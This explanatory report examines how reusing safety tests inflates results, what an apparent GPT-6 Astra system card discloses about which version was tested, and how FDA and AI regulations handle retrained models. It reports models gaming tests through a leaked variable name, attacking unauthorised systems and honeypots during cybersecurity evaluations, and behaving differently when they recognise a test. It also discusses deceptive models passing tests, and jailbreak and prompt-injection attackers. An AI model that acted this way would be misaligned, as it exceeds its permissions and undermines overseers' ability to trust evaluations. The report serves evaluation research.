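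They tested the method with a small language model that proposed up to eight changes per round to a system for predicting forest types. Each run had 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 test items. Across 30 runs, simply accepting the best-scoring change let through 75 false improvements, about 19% of all acceptances. The tree method accepted none and achieved almost the same final improvement, 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04. Dividing the allowance equally over all the comparisons also prevented false improvements, but the final improvement was only 2.35 points.

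Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told research agents based on Claude only whether each new model beat the previous best. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. Limiting the feedback this way also lets testers calculate a valid interval for each new best model. For 12 failures in 400 prompts, with up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, the upper limit is about 6.8% for the first model and 12.3% for the seventh improvement. The ordinary Wilson interval for the same count has an upper limit of 5.2%.

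### Years of reuse with little harm

Reusing a test often does less damage than these worst-case calculations suggest. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, even the careless method overstated the final improvement by only 0.4 percentage points.

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers had reused the same public test sets for about a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of labelled images (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018), and then one for the larger ImageNet collection (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Both times, they followed the original procedure for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could.

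Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models stayed in almost the same order, and those with higher original scores generally lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If reuse had caused the drop, recent models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to adapt to the old tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose only the easiest candidate images, the ImageNet scores returned almost to their original level.

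Deliberate misuse of the test data can also have small effects. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and language models and chose their settings, such as the learning rate, directly on the test data. This inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data was split. The ranking of the models hardly changed as long as every developer did the same.

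Several explanations have support:

- Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.
- *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image models make very similar predictions, which makes a test set last longer. In the extreme case, a chatbot that gives the same replies in every round has only one chance to pass a fixed test, however often the developer runs it.
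- Bertran and colleagues found that instructions of 32 tokens were largely enough for a fresh agent to reproduce a successful model without seeing the validation data. Such short instructions can't contain much information about individual test items.

### Why a safety test may be different

The image studies mainly show that models keep their rankings when a test is reused. A safety developer has to compare one model's failure rate with a fixed limit, and an error in that rate can put the model on the wrong side of the limit even when the ranking is unchanged.

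Safety tests also produce few failures. The best ImageNet models misclassified more than 2,700 of the 10,000 new images, so a handful of lucky results would not visibly change their error rates. The chatbot failed 12 times, so four fewer failures by chance would cut its measured failure rate by a third. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* points out that a test set withstands more reuse when models are more accurate. This is true of the absolute error, because chance variation shrinks as failures become rarer, but the variation shrinks more slowly than the failure rate. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points at a failure rate of 50%, or one twentieth of the rate. At a failure rate of 3%, it is 0.85 points, more than a quarter of the rate.

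The Ladder explanation is weaker for tests that measure several things at once, as safety tests often do. A new version of the chatbot might refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how the developer weighs the two. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that each added criterion gives a submission more ways to count as the best so far, which gives the developer more feedback to exploit. The required test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions for a single ranking, but with the square root of that number when there are enough criteria.

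Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by combining the answers of existing models. The attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average when the attacker could see results for each task, compared with about half when the attacker saw only the overall score. They don't know how often ordinary development has this problem.

The developer's aims matter too. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the results overstated performance by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A team that can't release its model until it passes a test has a similar incentive, even if nobody intends to cheat.

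Repeatedly splitting the test data can correct for some of this. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates the items used to choose a version from those used to score it, and averages over many such splits. But like the bootstrap, this method measures the whole process rather than the one model that users get.

### The dispute over Claude 4

In 2025, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist raised this problem about the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. According to the critic, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training, used the results to guide further training, and apparently stopped when the model passed enough of them. A model released this way passes because training continues until it does. It might be well aligned, but it might instead have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests, or be deceptive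 and aware that it was being tested. It could also be the first snapshot to pass by luck, and closely related models would often fail similar tests.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety when the developer can keep trying. A model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, while a very safe chatbot passes almost every time, so a first-attempt pass is about 20 times as likely from the very safe model. If the developer allows up to ten attempts with fresh prompts and the fixes between them do nothing, a model at the limit has a 40% chance of eventually passing, and the ratio falls to 2.5. If the fixes do work, a model that passes late is more likely to be safe, but the developer can't tell from the pass alone whether they did.

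Two Anthropic employees who had worked on the assessment disputed the description. One said the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment and had not trained the model on data resembling a fixed set of alignment tests. Much of the assessment consisted of testers searching for bad behaviour, which is harder to overfit than a fixed list of prompts. The employee granted that the same concern would eventually apply if a developer kept fixing the model until its best testers found nothing.

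The employee also accepted that the description was accurate for some more mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, which is what the chatbot's 400 prompts test.

The other employee said that the team stopped when it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team gave less weight to evaluations that had strongly influenced training. The employee acknowledged that there was no "completely strict train-test separation", since the team had not deliberately held back any evaluation until the end, but said that earlier snapshots and models had gone through similar tests and that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point.

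Giving less weight to heavily used evaluations is sensible, but it doesn't produce an error rate. To calculate one, an outsider would need to know at least how many snapshots the team tested, what feedback it received and what rule it used to stop. Another suggestion from the discussion was to reserve some evaluations for a single use after all other work is finished. But a developer whose model fails the final evaluation will presumably try to fix the model, and the reserved test will then have guided development too.

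## What do AI developers report about the version they tested?

To judge whether a published failure rate applies to the model they use, outsiders need to know which version the developer tested and what it changed afterwards. They also need to know whether the test items, or the people who wrote them, supplied training data, and how uncertain the result is. Developers who publish this information usually put it in the system card released with the model.

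OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it is long and detailed, and because OpenAI has revised it several times since releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI explains clearly how some tests relate to the model's training, but readers have to infer the relationship for others.

### Near-final and final versions

OpenAI is most specific about which version was tested when an outside organisation did the testing. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. OpenAI doesn't explain what changed between that version and the released one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested pre-release checkpoints, including one without the usual refusals. For most of its own robustness and alignment scores, OpenAI doesn't name the checkpoint, so readers have to assume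 the scores are for the released model.

OpenAI ran at least one test, a biology test with five candidate answers, on earlier checkpoints. Some of them inferred that only one answer was right, because a variable name in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether such results influenced which checkpoint it released.

Models also change after release, so even a test of the exact launch version may stop describing what users get after the next update. When OpenAI compares Astra with earlier models, the scores for those models may come from later versions than the ones it described at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has a similar warning.

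Other developers differ in which version they test. xAI reported results for a near-final checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast in 2025, but for Grok 4.20 in 2026 it said the results came from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise noted. Anthropic has tested several snapshots during training and then a release candidate.

The December 2024 system card for o1, an older OpenAI model, reported some safety tests on the released model, but the outside red-teaming and the tests for catastrophic risks were done on a near-final checkpoint. Critics objected that much of the card was not about the model that users received. According to the card, the later training had brought only small improvements in following formats and instructions, and OpenAI had determined that the earlier results still applied. This argument from stability may well have been correct, but it relied on OpenAI's judgement of the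 changes, without a known limit on their effect.

### Scores that changed after the launch

The published numbers for Astra changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. The first copies listed Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented facts, as 4.2%. A later copy listed it as 2%, and the next day it was 4.2% again. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back to 12.2%.

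OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the "exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run" (the scaffold is the software around the model). It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate for the available model. A few points matter little for a benchmark score of 80%, but three points are as large as the whole failure rate of the chatbot with 12 failures in 400.

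Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was larger than chance would explain. If each rate came from its own sample of 400 items, the gap would be 1.8 standard errors, which chance could plausibly explain. With 4,000 items in each sample, it would be 5.7 standard errors, and something about the model or the test must have changed.

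OpenAI also noted in the announcement that each score is the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. Picking the best of several settings inflates a model's score, just as picking the best of several checkpoints does, if the developer uses the same test to make the choice and to report the score.

A more serious accusation in 2025 was that Meta had published results from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the one it released. Meta denied this, but according to Forlini, Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. The evidence about Astra is much weaker, and some of the revisions favoured Anthropic's competing models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes to scores are not unusual, but he would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they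 revise a number.

OpenAI has done this for some later revisions. On 22 September, it replaced Astra's scores on a set of health tests and gave a misconfiguration as the reason.

### Fixes made after testing

OpenAI reports that its searches for jailbreaks before the release "identified additional jailbreaks that elicited exploit-development assistance", meaning help with writing attacks on software. It says it then put mitigations in place, which it continues to test with new and adapted attacks.

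The card doesn't show that OpenAI trained Astra on these failures. The mitigations may have been changes to the model, to the filters around it, or both. OpenAI measured the published jailbreak scores on the model alone, without the filters that protect it in use. The scores would therefore still be valid for the model if OpenAI only added a filter, but if it trained the model further, they would not cover the new version unless OpenAI ran the tests again.

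OpenAI separates two kinds of retesting. It ran regression tests with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. It then ran new searches with its latest automated attackers. Four private firms also tried to break the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

The training appears to have made the model refuse more harmless requests. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. SecureBio similarly found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but also 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

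### A held-out attacker

The card's clearest disclosure concerns a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write prompts that would get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, a model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This implies that the other half came from attackers that had also generated training data for Astra.

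OpenAI reports a refusal rate with a 95% interval for each category, but it combines the two halves. In a pre-launch statement, OpenAI also used Astra's combined refusal rate for cyberattacks, which was 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These combined figures don't show how Astra did on the held-out half alone.

The combined figures still limit what the failure rate on the held-out half could be. Because the halves are equal in size, it can't be more than twice the combined rate, and it is that high only if every failure was in the held-out half. For the older model, the worst case for the comparison is that it failed on every prompt in the other half. The last two columns of this table follow from these limits.

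| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, failure rate | Astra, failure rate (95% interval) | Sol on held-out half, at least | Astra on held-out half, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% | 2.7% (1.3–4.4%) | 88.4% | 5.4% |
| Biology, severe | 89.7% | 1.8% (0.5–3.2%) | 79.4% | 3.6% |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% | 5.3% (3.2–7.5%) | 56.8% | 10.6% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 1.7% (0.5–3.1%) | 3.4% | 3.4% |
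| Cyberattacks | 41.0% | 8.5% (5.6–11.6%) | 0% | 17.0% |

In the first three categories, Astra did far better than its predecessor on prompts from the held-out attacker, no matter how the failures were split between the two halves. Its resistance in these categories therefore can't come only from learning the habits of the attackers used in training. In the last two categories, the combined numbers are consistent with no improvement on the held-out half. That is unlikely, but OpenAI could rule it out by publishing separate results for the two halves.

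As OpenAI notes, these prompts are also easier for Astra than for the older models, because the attackers were targeting the older models. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks much better than attacks developed against it, which suggests that prompts written to defeat Astra would succeed more often than these.

OpenAI partly covers this with a second test, in which the attacker holds a conversation with Astra and adapts to its replies. OpenAI also held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones used in training. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models.

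### The same attacker in training and testing

The separation is weaker for prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the automated attacker the company uses for both purposes. GPT-Red learned by playing against a group of defending models. It received a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders received one when they resisted the attack and finished their tasks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It measured the success of GPT-Red's attacks in held-out environments, which are scenarios reserved for testing, such as an agent reading its email. Although these scenarios were new to the model, it had already trained on attacks in GPT-Red's style.

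Astra's training continued this approach, and OpenAI tested the result with the GPT-Red evaluations. The same attacker family was therefore used in both training and testing. Astra's card cites the GPT-5.6 card as the source of these evaluations, but the prompt-injection section in the July version of that card lists only two older tests. OpenAI has now dropped those two tests because recent models pass nearly all of them.

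OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of one set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Learning to resist such a strong attacker is useful, but a model's low failure rate against an attacker that helped train it doesn't give its failure rate against others.

A test by Gray Swan, an outside security firm, gives some idea of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. It used 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a third as high. On OpenAI's own test of indirect injections, the failure rate fell from 3.77%, presumably Sol's score, to 0.21%, one eighteenth as high.

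Allowing 15 attempts doesn't explain this gap. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, still a much smaller improvement than on OpenAI's test. The two tests used different scenarios, and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a familiar attacker. The gap is still a good reason to rely more on the outside figure.

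### Tests made from older models' mistakes

OpenAI uses what it calls Production Benchmarks to test its models on ordinary conversations about sensitive subjects. It built them from difficult cases in real use, in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Like other tests built from earlier models' failures, these benchmarks favour newer models.

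OpenAI doesn't state whether it also trained Astra on these conversations. The biology section gives more detail about a separate set of tests. The training data there included synthetic examples and examples from real use. The test prompts came from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, and OpenAI says explicitly that it held out the synthetic ones. Training and test data should resemble each other, so using the same types of source for both is normal and even desirable, as long as no item is in both.

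OpenAI discloses one case in which test material had probably reached the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training information ends. Newer material is one of the few sources of fresh test items for a model trained on most of the internet.

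### The honeypot and the revision of 9 September

OpenAI announced Astra as its best-aligned model. Part of the evidence was a honeypot test, which plants a tempting target to see whether a model will attack it. The test came after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

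A drop from more than half to zero could mean that the model learned a general respect for limits, or that OpenAI had trained it on situations much like the test. The original card did not make clear which was true. On 9 September, OpenAI added that it had not built honeypot training environments to target this evaluation or reproduce the incident, but that its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI also marked two other tests as built after Astra had finished training.

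| Test | What OpenAI says about its relation to training | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a blocked command | Built after training | 5% | 0% |
| Getting round a warning | Built after training | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking the honeypot | No training environments made to target it | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | Not stated | 52% | 0% |
| Unintended harm in office tasks, with a confirmation policy | Model trained to follow such policies | 8.0% | 3.0% |
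| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | Not stated; based on past work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first two tests come closest to a fresh test because the model was already finished, so their items can't have influenced it. They still represent situations that OpenAI invented, though. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised the message board test to bring out misbehaviour. If it revised the test by trying it on Sol, then selection inflated Sol's 52%, but OpenAI doesn't name the model it used in the card.

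Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the drops to zero looked more like the result of removing specific misbehaviours than of fixing the underlying tendency. If a developer trains against the cheating it detects, the model may learn which kinds of cheating get caught, and it would then score better on tests that look for the same kinds. He still guessed that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but he called for independent assessment, at every leading developer, of whether training is only hiding such problems.

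Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques the company had been developing since long before the incident. He said the honeypot was unlike anything in Astra's reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good results, and pointed to gains on a wide range of other tests. He also conceded that the card should have explained better where the improvements came from.

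The record supports Chen on whether OpenAI trained on the test, since the company has now denied this in some detail and nobody has produced contrary evidence. Greenblatt's broader concern is that training on similar behaviour elsewhere could produce a zero on this test without making the model equally reliable in other situations.

The same OpenAI card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which shows that the zero did not carry over to every similar situation. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often remarked that the environment might be a simulation, so it is unclear how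 it would behave if it thought the targets were real.

That awareness can also make good results less informative, so a test can be new to the model and still fail to show how it behaves with users. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI writes that evaluations in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated like contaminated ones, whose items the model saw in training.

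Whether a test is fresh also depends on the model being tested. On 22 September, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and ran slightly updated versions of several alignment tests on the whole family. OpenAI's statement that two tests came after training covers only Astra. The updates also raised the rate at which the old model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round a blocked command, from 5% of runs to 7.3%.

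### Where the intervals are missing

The jailbreak table is one of the few places where OpenAI gives intervals for the safety of the model's behaviour. Judging by their widths, each category probably had a little under 400 prompts, about as many as in the chatbot example. Elsewhere, OpenAI often reports only whether a change is statistically significant.

An error interval would have helped readers of the GPT-5.6 card. On the Production Benchmark for gore, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 70.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.5, but doesn't say how many items the test had. The scores of all seven models in the table match multiples of 1/65, so the test probably had 65 conversations. Sol would then have failed 19 of them, giving a 95% Wilson interval of about 20% to 41% for its failure rate. The apparent decline from GPT-5.5 would be a difference of six conversations,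 which chance could easily explain.

Astra never attacked the honeypot, but OpenAI's discussion of it gives percentages without the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the attack rate. OpenAI does caution that observing no attacks doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

OpenAI reports full counts for the replayed coding tasks, so readers can calculate the intervals. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had each model produce the next turn, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Assuming the tasks are independent, the Wilson intervals for the flag rate are 0.045% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.107% to 0.169% for Sol. These don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

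Part of the measured improvement could still come from the monitor, which detects misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less incriminating information than Sol's did. If the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the true improvement is smaller than the measured one, and the interval doesn't account for that.

Replaying real tasks also lets a developer check the method against actual use. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had really done. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for content that breaks OpenAI's rules and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release, because it had changed the method in the meantime.

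## What do regulators and standards require when a tested model is changed?

OpenAI largely decides which version of a model to test and what to publish about later changes. By contrast, makers of medical software in the United States need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device, and often need it again to change one.

The FDA traditionally authorised learning software only in "locked" form, so the model could not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed approving a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, so that the manufacturer could make those changes without a separate review each time. Such a plan needs a rule for deciding which updates are good enough to release, and some obvious rules fail when a manufacturer applies them repeatedly.

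### How quality can decline through a chain of approvals

Many comparisons in medicine use a non-inferiority test, which requires the researcher to show only that a new treatment isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if each new treatment becomes the standard for the next, small declines can add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this bio-creep.

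Suppose the chatbot's developer accepts any update whose failure rate is at most one percentage point above that of the version it replaces. The original fails on 3% of prompts, and each update raises the rate by half a point. After six updates the rate is 6%, twice the original, although every update met the standard. If the developer had compared each update with the original instead, it would have rejected the third, which had a failure rate of 4.5%.

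Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for diagnostic software. (Jean Feng later led the work on testing a series of updates as a tree.) They judged each model on its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. With $m_k(f)$ for the score of model $f$ on measure $k$, and $\epsilon_k$ for the margin, an update from $f$ to $f'$ is acceptable if

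$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

So an update has to improve something, and it can't make anything much worse. The margin in the simulations was five percentage points.

This rule doesn't prevent bio-creep. In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse measure alternating from one proposal to the next. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the current model, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

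Feng and colleagues counted an approval as bad if the new model was unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier. The table gives the highest average number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds and the sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

| The update must be acceptable compared with | Bad approvals, steady decline | Final sensitivity | Bad approvals, rise and fall | Final sensitivity |
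|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| The original model | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| Every approved model, with an error limit | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| (No updates allowed) | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |

In the first simulation, comparing new models only with the current model lowered sensitivity by about seven points and specificity by almost as much. Comparing only with the original model prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second simulation, where the original was so weak that a new model could pass despite being far worse than the one in use.

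The policy in the third row avoids both problems. It compares a new model with each approved version, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the model's full error allowance, because a bad approval can happen only if the model passes the first comparison it should have failed. The allowances for all the models tested within a window add up to a fixed limit, which was 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 rounds. Once a model's test leaves the window, its allowance becomes available again.

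This protection slows good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the current model on both measures, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strict policy, 77.1% under the policy that compares proposals only with the current model, and 79.0% under the policy that approves everything. Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

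The guarantee also assumes that the patient population stays the same and that every test uses newly collected data. In a simulation where the better of two models in one period became the worse one in another, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model would have scored 77.3% if left alone. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns from incoming data how readily to approve updates. The software may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions change only gradually, this keeps the average loss below that penalty plus a small margin. Chatbot developers may not be able to assume gradual change, since attackers can switch to a new kind of jailbreak overnight.

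Non-inferiority tests also need a lot of data when the margin is small. If the old and new chatbots both fail on 3% of prompts, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 400 fresh prompts, the new one has a 21% chance of passing a test with a margin of one percentage point at the usual 5% error level. For an 80% chance, the developer needs about 3,600 prompts per version. Testing both versions on the same fresh prompts would reduce that number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

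### What the FDA asks for after retraining

The FDA now calls an advance plan for updates a predetermined change control plan. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

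The FDA's version of December 2024, under the same title, explains in detail what such a plan should contain. Several of its recommendations address the problems that arise when a developer retrains a tested model:

- The manufacturer should explain how all the data used to train, tune and test the first version and every later version is related.
- It should keep the test data separate from development. If it plans to use the same test data more than once, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about it.
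- It should compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version.
- It should set the pass criteria in advance. If a change fails and the problem can't be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

The third recommendation guards against the bio-creep in the first simulation, but it doesn't require a comparison with the best version so far. Suppose a good update lowers the chatbot's failure rate from 3% to 1%, and each of the next five updates raises it by half a point. The rate ends at 3.5%, three and a half times its lowest level, yet with a margin of one point, every update passes against both the previous version and the original.

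The fourth has an exception. If the manufacturer investigates a failed test and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, it may run the test again. This is sensible when, for example, a scanner was broken, but a determined company could also use it to get a second attempt.

One of the FDA's invented examples shows the limits of a plan. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its manufacturer has a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained monitor passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. But if the company finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this, it needs a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

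The guidance isn't binding, and a company may propose another way of meeting the law. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, however, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. The FDA also recommends that the labelling summarise the current device's performance and leave out changes that aren't yet in the version available to users. A manufacturer that followed this advice could not present an old test result as the performance of a retrained device.

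### Limits on reusing test cases

*Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) is the FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans. Under this guidance, the FDA may treat a change to the training data or the algorithm's parameters as significant enough to require a new application, and simple refitting changes both.

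The FDA discourages repeated use of test cases, but recognises that scans with a reliable diagnosis are hard to collect and will consider reuse under several conditions. The manufacturer should draw the test cases at random from a larger and growing collection, and put a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each one. A "firewall" should keep the scans and the individual results from the algorithm's developers, who may see only summary scores. The manufacturer should also log every use of the data, including tests whose results it never reported to the FDA, which would let a reviewer see how many attempts it took to pass.

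The manufacturer should then report results separately for reused and new cases. If the chatbot failed on 2 of 200 reused prompts and 8 of 200 new ones, the developer would have reason to suspect that it had adapted to the reused prompts. This would not be proof, because chance alone would split ten failures at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The FDA acknowledges that these smaller groups will have wider intervals but considers the trend useful.

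The same guidance allows a manufacturer to add difficult cases to a test, such as small growths that doctors tend to miss. It rules out choosing cases by how the device itself performed on them. A test made from the chatbot's 12 failures would break this rule.

The firewall is the hardest of these conditions for a chatbot developer to accept, because a team fixing safety failures wants to read them. The developer therefore needs one set of prompts for finding problems and another for measuring the result.

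### Rules for general-purpose AI

The rules for general-purpose models apply to far more uses than a device plan does, but they are much less precise about testing. They mainly concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they don't cover many ordinary chatbot failures.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks. One way to comply is to follow the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, for example because further training has materially changed its capabilities or tendencies. If they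 made the change deliberately, they must complete the update before releasing the changed model.

The Code also relaxes some requirements for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. This brings the "no worse than before" argument of Littlewood and colleagues into regulation, along with the need to justify the belief that the new model is no worse.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The biggest of these developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely set the threshold themselves. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025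 with agreed amendments that bring it close to California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | Change that triggers a new test or report | Must the tested version be the released one? | Must the developer disclose how test and training data are related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Any change made under the plan | Yes, the manufacturer tests the modified device before releasing it | Yes, to the FDA, for every version |
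| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | One that materially undermines the safety case | The new assessment must cover the changed model, with lighter requirements if it is similarly safe | Only a general duty to evaluate rigorously |
| California's SB 53 (as signed) | A new or substantially modified model | Not specified | Not specified |

The developer would probably not consider fine-tuning the chatbot on 12 failures a material or substantial change, even though it could raise or lower the failure rate. Under the California law, a developer could apparently also report results for a near-final checkpoint, as long as this did not mislead readers about the risk.

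Two voluntary texts deal more directly with what a published result means. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025 that initially covered chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to report which model version they tested, how it relates to the one they launched, and how uncertain the results are. A developer that followed it would have to explain a phrase such as "near-final, representative version". NIST's statistical guidance helps evaluators state which quantity an interval describes, but it is about analysing results and doesn't require anyone to repeat a test after a change.

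### The cost of delay

Companies often object that strict rules for updates would keep improvements from the people who need them. The FDA gives this objection some weight. It says its change plans are often the "least burdensome" way to support repeated improvement. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) told clients that an authorised plan can considerably shorten the time it takes to bring better models to market.

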